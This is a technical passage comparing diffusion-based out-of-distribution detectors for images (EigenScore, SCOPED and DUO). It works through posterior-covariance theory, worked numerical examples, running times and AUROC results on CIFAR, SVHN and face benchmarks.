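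Subspace iteration uses these products to compute eigenvalues. It starts with $K$ random directions and repeats two steps. First, it multiplies each direction by $J$, which stretches components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues more than the others. Then it uses a QR decomposition to make the directions perpendicular and unit length. Without the second step, all $K$ directions would turn towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

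Suppose an image has only two pixels, the noise level is $\sigma = 2$, and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.2, so the eigenvalues of the covariance are four times as large, 2.8 and 0.8. If we start with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, multiplying by $J$ gives $(0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$. The QR decomposition then rescales the first vector to length 1, which gives

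$$q_1 = (0.949,\ 0.316).$$

From the second vector it subtracts the part that points along $q_1$. This leaves $(-0.07, 0.21)$, which becomes

$$q_2 = (-0.316,\ 0.949)$$

after rescaling. That completes one iteration. In the next one, multiplying $q_1$ and $q_2$ by $J$ gives vectors of length 0.694 and 0.221, and these lengths are the new estimates of the eigenvalues. Multiplied by $\sigma^2 = 4$, they become 2.77 and 0.89, already close to the correct 2.8 and 0.8.

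In this example, each iteration multiplies the first direction's remaining error by about 0.2/0.7. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the iteration takes much longer to separate their eigenvectors, but this has little effect on a detector that only sums the eigenvalues.

The method assumes that the Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Miyasawa's identity guarantees this for an ideal denoiser, because every covariance matrix has these properties, but a trained network may violate both. Lengths are never negative, so the algorithm would count a negative eigenvalue as a positive one. Its output for a trained network is therefore best understood as measuring how strongly the network responds to small changes in its input, and only approximately as a variance. This matters most for OOD inputs, where the network is likely to be furthest from ideal.

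### EigenScore

With the eigenvalues available, EigenScore takes six steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image at a chosen noise level.
2. Use subspace iteration to find the $K$ largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance at this noisy image.
3. Add up these eigenvalues.
4. Repeat the first three steps with new noise and average the sums.
5. Subtract the mean of this average over ID images at the same noise level, and divide by its standard deviation.
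6. Do the same for the other noise levels and add up the results.

Shoushtari and colleagues use three eigenvalues and 20 noise draws. In some experiments they replace the average with the median or keep the draws separate. If $\bar m_\sigma(x)$ is the average from step 4, and $\mu_\sigma$ and $\tau_\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over ID images, the detection score is

$$s(x) = \sum_\sigma \frac{\bar m_\sigma(x) - \mu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} .$$

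Without step 5, noise levels with large eigenvalues would dominate the sum. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the posterior variance is 0.8 at $\sigma = 1$ and 3.2 at $\sigma = 4$, regardless of the input. After standardisation, a value of 2 at any noise level means two standard deviations above the ID average. Steps 5 and 6 use only ID data, but Shoushtari and colleagues choose the noise levels on a validation set that includes OOD images.

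EigenScore keeps the three largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along the three most uncertain directions, and discards the other 3,069. By a theorem of Ky Fan, no other three perpendicular directions have more total variance, but these three may not be the most informative about whether an image is OOD.

Shoushtari and colleagues also argue that the small eigenvalues are uninformative at high noise levels. They rely on an incorrect lemma, which states that all eigenvalues approach $\sigma^2$ as the noise grows and would make the small ones indistinguishable from noise. In the one-dimensional example, the lemma gives a variance of about 16 at $\sigma = 4$, but the true value is 3.2, and the variance never exceeds 4, the variance of the ID data. They correctly show that the second derivatives of the log-density shrink like $1/\sigma^2$, but then treat $\sigma^2$ times these derivatives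 as vanishing. Javid and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of Gaussians, the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the ID data. It therefore hardly depends on the input at high noise levels, so these levels are still of little use. But this applies to all the eigenvalues, so it is no reason to prefer the large ones.

EigenScore also discards the eigenvectors. Uncertainty about a moustache and uncertainty about a shadow get the same detection score if their variances are equal. Shoushtari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and one of their examples suggests that the eigenvectors could be useful. They gave the same noisy photograph of a face to a model trained on faces and to one trained on CIFAR-100. The face model's first eigenvector was concentrated in a few parts of the image, while the CIFAR-100 model's was spread over much of it. A detector could measure this spread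 without extra network evaluations, since subspace iteration already produces the eigenvectors.

The eigenvectors could also help a radiologist interpret an alarm, because they show where in the image the uncertainty lies. Manor and Michaeli restrict the calculation to one region by setting all entries of $v$ outside that region to zero in every iteration. A hospital could use the same technique to compute a separate detection score for a suspicious region.

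### SCOPED

A much cheaper alternative is to estimate the trace of the Jacobian, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues, without finding any of them individually. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, combine the trace with the squared norm of the score function. They start from a standard result in statistics. For data from a distribution with density $p$, the average squared norm of $\nabla \log p$ equals the average of $-\operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 \log p$, a measure of how sharply the log-density curves downwards. At noise level $\sigma$, they compute the ratio

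$$T = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(x_\sigma) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 \log p(x_\sigma)} ,$$

which should be close to 1 for typical samples from a high-dimensional distribution.

Tweedie's formula and Miyasawa's identity show how this ratio depends on the posterior covariance. Substituting them gives

$$T = \frac{\lVert x_\sigma - D(x_\sigma) \rVert^2}{n\sigma^2 - \operatorname{tr}\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma]} ,$$

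where $n$ is the number of values in the image. The numerator is the squared size of the noise that the denoiser removes. In the denominator, $n\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the noise that the detector added, and the trace is the part that the denoiser can't separate from the image. The denominator therefore estimates how much noise the denoiser should remove from an ID image. The ratio rises above 1 if it removes more than expected and falls below 1 if it removes less.

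Suppose an image has 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 4 for ID data, and the noise level is 1. The ratio averages 1 for ID images, with a standard deviation of 0.026. It averages 0.4 for OOD images with variance 1, and is about 80 for an image whose values are all 20. The ratio separates both kinds of OOD image from ID images, including the low-variance ones that reconstruction error ranks as more normal than ID images. In this example, the trace is the same for all images, so only the numerator separates them.

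Barkley and colleagues observed the predicted behaviour in data from a simulated humanoid robot. A diffusion model trained on one task, such as walking, gave ratios close to 1 for data from that task. For data from another task, such as standing, the ratios were higher and much more spread out. With photographs, the ratio depends on the dataset, the model and the noise level, so a fixed threshold around 1 would be unreliable. The photograph experiments also use a single model trained on faces, whichever dataset is ID, but the theoretical average of 1 applies only to data from the model's training distribution.

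They therefore fit a density to the ratios of ID images and use its negative logarithm as the detection score, as DiffPath does with its six statistics. They compute this score at two noise levels, a very low one that preserves fine detail and an intermediate one, and take the larger score. They choose both levels using only ID data. They estimate the trace with Hutchinson's method, which uses random vectors and is also used to compute the likelihood with the probability-flow ODE. They report that one vector per noise level is often enough.

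The implementation also multiplies the ratio by the sign of the sum of the score function's entries. This sign indicates whether the denoiser would make the noisy image brighter or darker overall. Barkley and colleagues say that it resolves an ambiguity in the sign of the ratio, but the formula above has no such ambiguity. The sign is more accurately described as an extra statistic, like the sums of first powers in DiffPath.

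SCOPED keeps the total variance of the plausible clean images but not how it is divided among directions, so one eigenvalue of 100 has the same effect on the ratio as a hundred eigenvalues of 1. If an OOD image raises a few eigenvalues by a small fraction of the total, EigenScore could detect it while the trace would barely change.

### DUO

Miyasawa's identity describes only the network's output. Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity in an earlier layer because later layers can weaken or cancel a useful response. In their example, ID data lie on two parallel sheets and OOD data lie halfway between them. An inner layer could represent the probability that the clean image belongs to the upper sheet, and the output multiplies changes in this probability by the distance between the sheets. In one of their calculations, this distance is 0.5, and squared sensitivity to the choice of sheet reaches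 1/32 in the inner layer but only 1/128 at the output. Eight other directions have a squared sensitivity of 1/50 in both. The sum of the three largest values therefore responds to uncertainty about the sheet in the inner layer, but at the output it is the same for every input.

Sensitivity can also distinguish ID from OOD inputs when the layer's values can't. In another example from the same paper, ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the layer returns them unchanged. OOD inputs are uniform between 2 and 2.5, and the layer returns $2(x - 2)$. The layer's values are then uniform between 0 and 1 for both groups, but the squared slope is 1 for every ID input and 4 for every OOD input.

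DUO computes its detection score as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at three noise levels, with one draw at each.
2. At each level, choose 32 random directions and move the noisy image a short distance forwards and backwards along each. Record how much the chosen layer's activations change.
3. Arrange the 32 responses as the rows of a matrix $R$, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^\top$.
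4. Standardise the sums on ID images and combine them across noise levels, giving more weight to levels where the sum varies less among ID images.
5. Apply the denoiser once at each of five noise levels, compute the reconstruction errors, standardise them on ID images and add them up.
6. Standardise the two totals from steps 4 and 5 on ID images and take their weighted average.

The matrix $RR^\top$ has only 32 rows and columns, so finding its eigenvalues takes little computation. DUO is faster than EigenScore mainly because it does not use subspace iteration. However, its random directions approximate the Jacobian much more roughly. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, 32 random directions capture on average only about 1% of the squared response along any particular pattern. The three largest eigenvalues of $RR^\top$ therefore mix the strongest patterns with many weaker ones, and the result lies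 between EigenScore's sum and a trace.

Before scoring inputs, DUO chooses a layer using ID images and rotated or flipped copies of them, which stand in for OOD data. It keeps the layer whose sensitivity separates the copies from the originals with the highest AUROC. For the CIFAR-10 model, this was a layer in the middle of the decoder, the half of the network that builds up the output image, with an AUROC of 0.87. For the model trained on house numbers, the best layer reached only 0.69. DUO also uses the copies to set the weight of reconstruction error in step 6. This weight ranged from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for faces.

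This procedure requires images that have a usual orientation. Mammograms and chest X-rays do, but microscope images of tissue generally don't. A rotated tissue image is still an ID image, so no layer should separate rotated images from the originals, and the choice of layer would be close to arbitrary. *GEPC*, by contrast, relies on ID data staying typical after such transformations. A hospital could use other changes instead of rotation, as Javid and colleagues did when they applied DUO to recorded robot movements, with changes including time reversal and added noise.

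DUO's sensitivity relies on the general idea that uncertain inputs make a network respond more strongly to small changes, but it is not strictly a covariance score. Even at the output layer of an ideal denoiser, it would reflect squared eigenvalues, and in an inner layer no identity connects it to the plausible clean images. It can't be interpreted as a variance in pixel values, and it doesn't provide the eigenvectors that show where in the image the uncertainty lies. The reconstruction error adds a direct comparison with the original image, which the posterior covariance lacks, and this comparison would detect the input of 20 in the Gaussian example.

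### Evaluations and running time

Javid and colleagues measured how long six detectors take to score a single image on one A100 data-centre graphics card. The last column gives the time per network evaluation.

| Detector | Network evaluations | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 19.1 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 1.4 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10.3 |
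| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 9.4 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 29.0 |

DUO uses 192 evaluations for three noise levels with 32 directions each and two evaluations per direction, and the reconstruction errors bring the total to 197. Javid and colleagues don't break down the 7,000 for EigenScore, but the number is plausible. With five noise levels and 20 draws at each, it allows 70 evaluations per draw. Finding three eigenvalues takes six evaluations per iteration, so that would be enough for 11 iterations. The number of evaluations is proportional to both the number of noise levels and the number of draws, so a hospital could make EigenScore several times faster by reducing either.

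The number of evaluations is a poor guide to the running time. DiffPath needs a twentieth as many evaluations as DUO but takes slightly longer, because each step along its path starts where the previous one ended. DUO's evaluations don't depend on one another, so the graphics card can process many at once. EigenScore is in between, because it can process all directions and noise draws at once, but its iterations must run in order.

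The timings do not include SCOPED. At two noise levels, it needs two ordinary evaluations and two Jacobian-vector products. Barkley and colleagues count each product as roughly one more evaluation, for a total of about four. The computations at the two noise levels are independent, so SCOPED should be at least as fast as GEPC on the same hardware, though only a direct measurement could confirm this.

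For a single patient, the 9.48 seconds that EigenScore takes may be acceptable, since a radiologist is unlikely to read the image immediately. The difference matters more for large collections. Scoring 22,673 images one at a time, the number in the Swiss mammography study, would take about 60 hours with EigenScore and less than two with DUO. Standardising the scores on a calibration set of 500 images would take 79 minutes with EigenScore and a little over two minutes with DUO, not counting the time needed to choose a layer.

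Real mammograms would take longer because they are far larger than the 32 by 32 pixel images in the main benchmark. Memory can also be a constraint. For 256 by 256 images, Javid and colleagues had to reduce the number of random directions from 32 to 8, which lowers the number of evaluations to 53 but makes the estimate of the network's sensitivity rougher.

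## When posterior covariance rises on unfamiliar inputs and when it does not

EigenScore works only if the posterior covariance is larger at unfamiliar inputs than at familiar ones. Shoushtari and colleagues derive this increase from theory, but the derivation has two gaps, and the covariance can fail to increase even with an ideal denoiser. It rises for inputs that lie between groups of training data, but may stay the same or fall for inputs beyond the training data.

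### From divergence to covariance

As before, let $p$ and $q$ be the ID and OOD distributions, and $D_p$ and $D_q$ the ideal denoisers for each. The argument starts from an identity for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For OOD data, it reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) = \int_0^\infty \Big( \mathbb{E}_q\lVert x - D_p(x_\sigma)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_q\lVert x - D_q(x_\sigma)\rVert^2 \Big)\, \frac{d\sigma}{\sigma^3} .$$

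The bracket is the extra error from denoising OOD data with the ID denoiser instead of the OOD denoiser. It is never negative, and its integral over all noise levels equals the divergence between the two distributions. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the ID data have variance 4 and the OOD data have variance 1, the integral and the divergence are both 0.318 nats.

The second premise, noted in the previous section, is that the ideal denoiser's average error on ID data equals the average trace of the posterior covariance. Both premises are correct. Shoushtari and colleagues conclude from them that OOD inputs have a larger error under the ID denoiser, and therefore a larger posterior covariance.

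The first gap is that the identity compares two denoisers on the same data, whereas a detector applies one denoiser to two kinds of data. In the Gaussian example at $\sigma = 1$, the ID denoiser's error on OOD data (0.68) is higher than the OOD denoiser's, as the identity requires, but lower than the ID denoiser's error on ID data (0.80). The identity allows this because it does not involve the error on ID data. The decomposition into denoisability gap and mismatch, from a later paper that Shoushtari also co-wrote, shows the same thing.

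EigenScore's comparison of a face model with a CIFAR-100 model has this gap too. On the same photographs of faces, the CIFAR-100 model had the larger eigenvalues. This shows that uncertainty about a given image is higher under the wrong model. But detection depends on a given model's uncertainty being higher for out-of-distribution images, which this comparison doesn't show.

The second gap is that a large error on OOD data does not imply a large covariance. The trace of the posterior covariance equals the average error only if the noisy inputs come from ID data. For OOD data, the decomposition by Javid and colleagues gives the ID denoiser's average error as the OOD denoiser's own error plus the mismatch. Neither term contains the ID posterior covariance, which the detector estimates.

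This gap remains even when the first one does no harm. If the OOD data have variance 16 instead of 1, the ID denoiser's error is 1.28 on them and 0.80 on ID data, so reconstruction error ranks the two groups correctly on average. But the posterior variance is 0.80 at every noisy input, whether ID or OOD.

EigenScore's derivation also replaces the trace of the posterior covariance with the three largest eigenvalues, assuming that the rest contribute almost nothing. If an image has 3,072 independent values with equal variance, all the eigenvalues are equal and three of them make up only about 0.1% of the trace. The assumption is more plausible for photographs, where a few patterns can dominate the variance, but it has to be checked for each dataset.

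The abstract of the version that Shoushtari and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 still describes the covariance as a consistent signal, with a larger trace and larger leading eigenvalues on OOD inputs. That is a fair hypothesis to test on images, but their theory does not establish it.

### Curvature, not distance

Differentiating Tweedie's formula and substituting the result into Miyasawa's identity shows what the covariance does depend on:

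$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] = \sigma^2 I + \sigma^4\, \nabla^2 \log p(x_\sigma) .$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 \log p$ contains the second derivatives of the log-density, which describe its curvature. The posterior variance is below $\sigma^2$ where the log-density curves downwards, as it does around a peak, and above $\sigma^2$ where it curves upwards, as it does in a valley between two peaks. The formula does not depend on the height of the log-density, so an extremely improbable input can still have an ordinary covariance.

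A single Gaussian is the extreme case because its log-density is quadratic, with the same curvature everywhere. If the ID data are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the posterior covariance is $\sigma^2\Sigma(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ for every input. The covariance score is therefore constant, and its AUROC is 0.5 against any OOD data, however distant. The likelihood score does worse than this on the half-variance samples, which it ranks almost perfectly backwards.

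With two groups of training data, the covariance starts to carry information. Suppose half of the ID data come from a Gaussian centred at −3 and half from one centred at 3, each with variance 1, and let $\sigma = 1$. Three noisy inputs give the following values:

| Noisy input | Posterior variance | Log-density of the noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the groups) | 2.75 | −3.52 |
| 3 (centre of a group) | 0.501 | −1.96 |
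| 12 (far outside) | 0.500 | −22.2 |

If we knew which group the clean input came from, its posterior variance would be 0.5. At 0, both groups are equally plausible. The estimate is −1.5 under one and 1.5 under the other, and this spread adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance. At 3, the odds against the lower group are about 8,000 to 1, so the extra term almost disappears. At 12, the odds are far more extreme, so the variance stays near 0.5 even though the input is nothing like the training data.

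The covariance score therefore detects the input between the groups but not the distant one. The likelihood score detects both, but it separates the input at 0 from ID data less clearly than the covariance score does. About 4% of noisy ID values have a log-density below −3.52, while no value at all has a posterior variance above 2.75.

A clean input of 12 has a posterior variance of 0.50 regardless of the noise, while the ID average is 0.62, so the distant input looks slightly more normal than the average ID input. Noise raises the ID average because it sometimes pushes an ID input towards the middle, where the variance is higher. In an archive with images from one dark and one bright scanner, a new scanner of intermediate brightness could raise the covariance, while one much brighter than both could lower it.

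Far from the data, the posterior covariance depends on the tails of the training distribution. If the log-density falls linearly rather than quadratically, as it does for a Laplace distribution, its curvature vanishes far from the centre. The posterior variance then rises towards $\sigma^2$, so distant inputs score higher than inputs near the centre, but the score levels off and barely differs between distant and very distant inputs.

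If the ID data occupy a bounded region, the posterior variance can fall sharply for inputs outside it. In the earlier example, every ID input is −1 or +1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the posterior variance averages about 0.07 for ID inputs and only 0.0005 for an input of 2, because the noisy version of 2 is almost always so close to +1 that −1 is no longer plausible. A detector that flags large covariances would rank this input as more normal than all the training data. But the input's reconstruction error is close to 1, about 14 times the ID average, so DUO's reconstruction term is useful for inputs like this.

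It is also a reason to prefer a two-sided rule like the one Barkley and colleagues use in SCOPED, which flags unusually small values as well as unusually large ones. EigenScore flags only high totals.

### Two sheets and the plane between them

Javid and colleagues prove that the covariance can rank inputs correctly where reconstruction error ranks them backwards. In their model, half of the ID data lie on one flat sheet and half on a parallel sheet at distance $\omega$. The OOD data lie on a third sheet halfway between them. The data follow the same Gaussian distribution within each sheet, so ID and OOD inputs differ only in their position perpendicular to the sheets.

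Let $h = \omega/2$ be the distance from the middle plane to either sheet, and let $u$ be the noisy input's coordinate in that direction, measured from the middle. The ideal denoiser estimates the clean coordinate as $h\tanh(hu/\sigma^2)$, and its posterior variance is

$$v(u) = h^2 - h^2\tanh^2(hu/\sigma^2) .$$

This variance is largest at $u = 0$, where both sheets are equally plausible, and shrinks as $u$ moves away from 0 in either direction. Noisy OOD inputs are centred on $u = 0$ and noisy ID inputs on $u = \pm h$. Since the noise is the same for both, OOD inputs land near $u = 0$ more often. Their average variance $V_{\text{OOD}}$ is therefore larger than the ID average $V_{\text{ID}}$ at every noise level.

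The reconstruction error behaves differently. An OOD input has a true coordinate of 0, so its squared error across the sheets is the square of the estimate, which averages $h^2 - V_{\text{OOD}}$. For ID inputs, the average squared error is $V_{\text{ID}}$. The errors within the sheets are equal on average and cancel, so the difference between OOD and ID error is

$$h^2 - V_{\text{OOD}} - V_{\text{ID}} .$$

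With little noise, the denoiser can tell the sheets apart, both variances are close to zero, and OOD inputs have the larger error. With a lot of noise, both variances approach $h^2$ and the difference approaches $-h^2$.

The example with ID inputs at −1 and +1 and OOD inputs at 0 is the simplest version of this model, with $h = 1$:

| Noise level | Reconstruction error, ID | Reconstruction error, OOD | Posterior variance, ID | Posterior variance, OOD |
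|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

At $\sigma = 2$ the posterior variance ranks the groups correctly, but by a margin of only 0.03. With a single noise draw per input, the AUROC of the variance is 0.86 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.54 at $\sigma = 2$. Averaging over many draws would bring both AUROCs to 1, because in this model all ID inputs share one average variance and all OOD inputs share another. Real images vary more within each group. Javid and colleagues found that extra noise draws hardly changed the AUROC on their benchmark, and concluded that most of the variation comes from the images, in which case a margin as small as 0.03 would be of little use.

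The result also depends on how many eigenvalues the detector keeps. It always holds for the full trace, but for the sum of the $K$ largest eigenvalues it holds only if the $K$-th largest posterior variance within a sheet is below $\omega^2/4$. Otherwise the $K$ largest eigenvalues all come from directions within the sheets, and the sum omits the direction across them. Suppose the sheets are 2 apart and the data have variance 4 in each of three or more directions within a sheet. At $\sigma = 2$, the posterior variance in each of these directions is 2, while the variance across the sheets never exceeds 1. A score with three eigenvalues is then identical for every input, although the trace still separates the groups. At $\sigma = 1$, the variance in each direction within the sheets falls to 0.8, so the condition holds. Keeping only a few large eigenvalues can therefore hide a shift completely,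 although it can help when a shift affects only the most uncertain directions.

The theorem's most restrictive condition is that the OOD data lie exactly between the sheets, where uncertainty about the group is greatest. An input on the far side of either sheet, like the input of 2 in the earlier example, can have lower variance than the training data.

The same mechanism works with more than two groups. For a mixture of Gaussians, Javid and colleagues split the posterior covariance into two parts: the average covariance within each group and a term for how much the groups' estimates differ. The denoised image is an average of those estimates, so it doesn't show how much they differ, but the covariance does. In the example with groups at −3 and 3, a noisy input of 0 gives 0.5 for the first part and 2.25 for the second.

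One experiment used simulated mixtures of two and four groups in 16 dimensions, with ideal denoisers and exact covariances at $\sigma = 2$. With four groups, giving each group more directions of variation lowered the AUROC of reconstruction error from about 0.61 to 0.30, while the covariance score stayed near 0.72. However, the experiment favours the covariance score in two ways. The OOD data were centred on the mean of the groups' centres, so they were again in the middle, and the number of eigenvalues matched the number of relevant directions, which is unknown for real images.

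### What happens at high noise

More noise makes the groups harder to tell apart, which might seem to make the covariance more informative. It does make the covariance larger, but for all inputs alike. EigenScore's lemma gives the wrong limit, and the curvature formula gives the right one. With heavy noise, the noisy data are nearly Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma + \sigma^2 I$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of the ID data, whatever their distribution. The formula becomes

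$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] \approx \sigma^2 I - \sigma^4(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} = \sigma^2\,\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} ,$$

which approaches $\Sigma$.

For ID data with groups at −3 and 3 and an overall variance of 10, the input has little effect on the posterior variance at $\sigma = 10$. The posterior variance is 9.81 at a noisy input of 0, 9.74 at 3 and 8.78 at 12. The values at 0 and 3 differ by only 0.07, compared with 2.25 at $\sigma = 1$. A single noise draw typically moves an input by about 10, which changes the variance far more than replacing an ID input of 3 with an OOD input of 0.

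Javid and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian mixtures, the average difference between OOD and ID covariance scores tends to zero as the noise grows. This holds for the trace and for any number of leading eigenvalues. The same theorem shows that reconstruction error keeps a signal. At very high noise, the denoiser returns the mean of the training data for every input, so the difference between OOD and ID error tends to

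$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_q - \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_p + \lVert \mu_q - \mu_p \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the two distributions. This signal can have the wrong sign. For the two groups above, it is 134 if every OOD input is 12, but −10 if every OOD input is 0.

Shoushtari and colleagues' advice to leave out very high noise levels therefore still holds, and their experiments mostly support it. When they extended EigenScore from five noise levels to ten, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.778 to 0.627. The AUROC of the largest eigenvalue alone also fell as the noise increased, and the AUROCs of the second and third eigenvalues fell faster.

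CIFAR-100 against faces is an exception. With five fairly low noise levels the AUROC was 0.448, so the faces tended to have the smaller eigenvalues. It rose to 0.589 with ten levels, and to 0.700 with two higher levels that Shoushtari and colleagues had selected on validation images that included faces. This is consistent with the limit theorem, which covers only the limiting behavior and not which noise level gives the strongest signal. But the sign of the difference can evidently change with the noise level, and a builder with only ID images cannot tell whether it has.

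### Trained networks away from their training data

All the exact cases assume an ideal denoiser. A trained network can have a small training error but the wrong derivatives at OOD inputs, and the covariance score relies on those derivatives.

The problem is easiest to see at low noise. With ID inputs at −1 and +1 and $\sigma = 0.05$, the ideal denoiser's output jumps from −1 to +1 within a very narrow interval around 0. The posterior variance averages 0.04 for an OOD input of 0 and is practically zero for ID inputs. Now suppose a network returns 0 for every noisy input between −0.5 and 0.5 and is ideal everywhere else. Its training error is almost unchanged, because noise would have to move an ID input by ten standard deviations to reach this band. But the network's output is flat around 0, so the estimated variance there is zero and no longer distinguishes the OOD input from ID inputs.

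Javid and colleagues take this further with the two sheets. They flatten the ideal denoiser around the middle plane and let it catch up just outside, where noisy ID inputs are more common than noisy OOD ones. The network's output is then more sensitive on average for ID inputs, which reverses the ranking. They bound the extra training error by

$$\frac{2\,\omega^2 e^{-\zeta^2/128}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\omega}{\sigma} .$$

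If the sheets are 40 noise standard deviations apart, as in the example with $\sigma = 0.05$, the bound is less than a ten-millionth of $\omega^2$. At $\zeta = 4$, the smallest separation considered, it is $0.18\,\omega^2$, which is not small compared with the total variance across the sheets, $0.25\,\omega^2$. The construction therefore proves that good denoising does not guarantee a correct covariance ranking at low noise. It does not show how often training produces such a network.

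Real networks may depart from the ideal more systematically. Javid and colleagues attribute their model's good reconstruction of OOD images to adaptation to the geometry of the input, citing *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2024). If a network suppresses small changes in any smooth area as noise, even in unfamiliar images, its output would respond weakly to changes in a plain OOD image, and the estimated covariance would be small. This is an inference from the cited work. If it holds, the covariance score would have the same bias towards simple images that affects likelihood and reconstruction error.

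Measurements on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, are mixed. Shoushtari and colleagues show histograms in which SVHN images have larger eigenvalue sums than CIFAR-10 images. Javid and colleagues measured how strongly the denoiser's output responds to 32 random changes in the input. On average, it responded to SVHN images about as strongly as to ID images, or less strongly. The two measurements are not equivalent, since random directions miss much of what the leading eigenvectors capture and the second study reports only one noise level for this test. In the same test, the best inner layers did respond more strongly to SVHN than to ID images. At least for these networks, some information about unfamiliar inputs is present inside the denoiser but weak or missing in its output, which is where EigenScore measures it.

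## Comparing the scores on image benchmarks

Most papers on diffusion-based detectors test them on the same small images. The standard benchmark has four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). Researchers resize all images to 32 by 32 pixels and use each dataset in turn as the ID data, with the other three as OOD data. This gives 12 pairs. A separate near-OOD test uses each CIFAR dataset as ID data, with the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs from 200 object classes) as OOD data.

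Javid and colleagues provide the widest comparison on these pairs. They follow Shoushtari and colleagues' protocol for EigenScore and test each pair on 500 ID and 500 OOD images. The table gives the average AUROC over all 12 pairs and the results for six of them, with the ID dataset named first.

| Detector | Average | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, SVHN | Faces, SVHN | CIFAR-100, faces |
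|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.545 | 0.481 | 0.753 | 0.484 |
| Complexity correction | 0.576 | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.540 | 0.469 | 0.755 | 0.466 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.944 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.496 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.964 | 0.887 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.877 | 0.821 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.953 | 0.563 |
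| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.810 | 0.661 | 0.888 | 0.427 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.986 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.544 |

EigenScore and DUO have the highest averages. SCOPED also uses the posterior covariance, but it does worse than DDPM-OOD, DiffPath and GEPC, so measuring the covariance does not guarantee a good detector.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

EigenScore's average is 0.021 higher than DDPM-OOD's, and the whole difference comes from one pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Over the other 11 pairs, EigenScore averages 0.834 and DDPM-OOD averages 0.835. EigenScore's advantage on this benchmark is therefore mainly in near-OOD detection.

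CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of photograph and differ mainly in which objects they show, so smoothness and sharpness do little to distinguish them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, EigenScore and DUO reach about 0.88, while the detectors in the table that measure neither leading eigenvalues nor inner-layer sensitivity score between 0.55 and 0.62. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, EigenScore and DUO reach only about 0.65, and all the others fall below 0.5. A model trained on 100 classes has learned a broader distribution, so CIFAR-10 images may differ less from what it has learned, but neither paper tests this explanation.

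The results for Tiny ImageNet are harder to interpret. DiffPath has an AUROC of 0.993 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 0.995 with CIFAR-100, although it can barely tell the two CIFAR datasets apart. Javid and colleagues conclude that its statistics suit this shift. A simpler possible explanation is resizing, since Tiny ImageNet images are shrunk from 64 by 64 pixels for the test, while CIFAR images are already 32 by 32. Heng and colleagues had already found that such a difference inflated DiffPath's AUROC. In the same two tests, DUO reaches 0.952 and 0.855 and EigenScore 0.899 and 0.755, and resizing may have helped them too. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a cleaner test of whether a method detects new content, because the images in both datasets are the same size.

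### House numbers and faces as OOD data

DDPM-OOD beats EigenScore by 0.10 to 0.21 on all three pairs with SVHN as the OOD data. This is probably because it uses LPIPS, which relies on a classifier trained on labelled photographs. However, DUO beats DDPM-OOD on two of the three pairs without such a classifier.

Javid and colleagues also tested the two parts of DUO separately. Over the 12 pairs, the average AUROC is 0.704 for reconstruction error, 0.856 for sensitivity and 0.897 for the two combined. Adding reconstruction error to sensitivity helps most when SVHN is the ID data, raising the AUROC from 0.86–0.90 to above 0.99. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it lowers the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.839 because reconstruction error ranks the images in the wrong order. Shoushtari and colleagues made a similar comparison for EigenScore. With the same noise levels and noise draws, squared error averaged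 0.652 and the three largest eigenvalues averaged 0.834.

DUO's average is 0.897 when it adds up the three largest eigenvalues of its response matrix. The average falls to 0.892 when it uses only the largest and to 0.862 when it adds up all 32.

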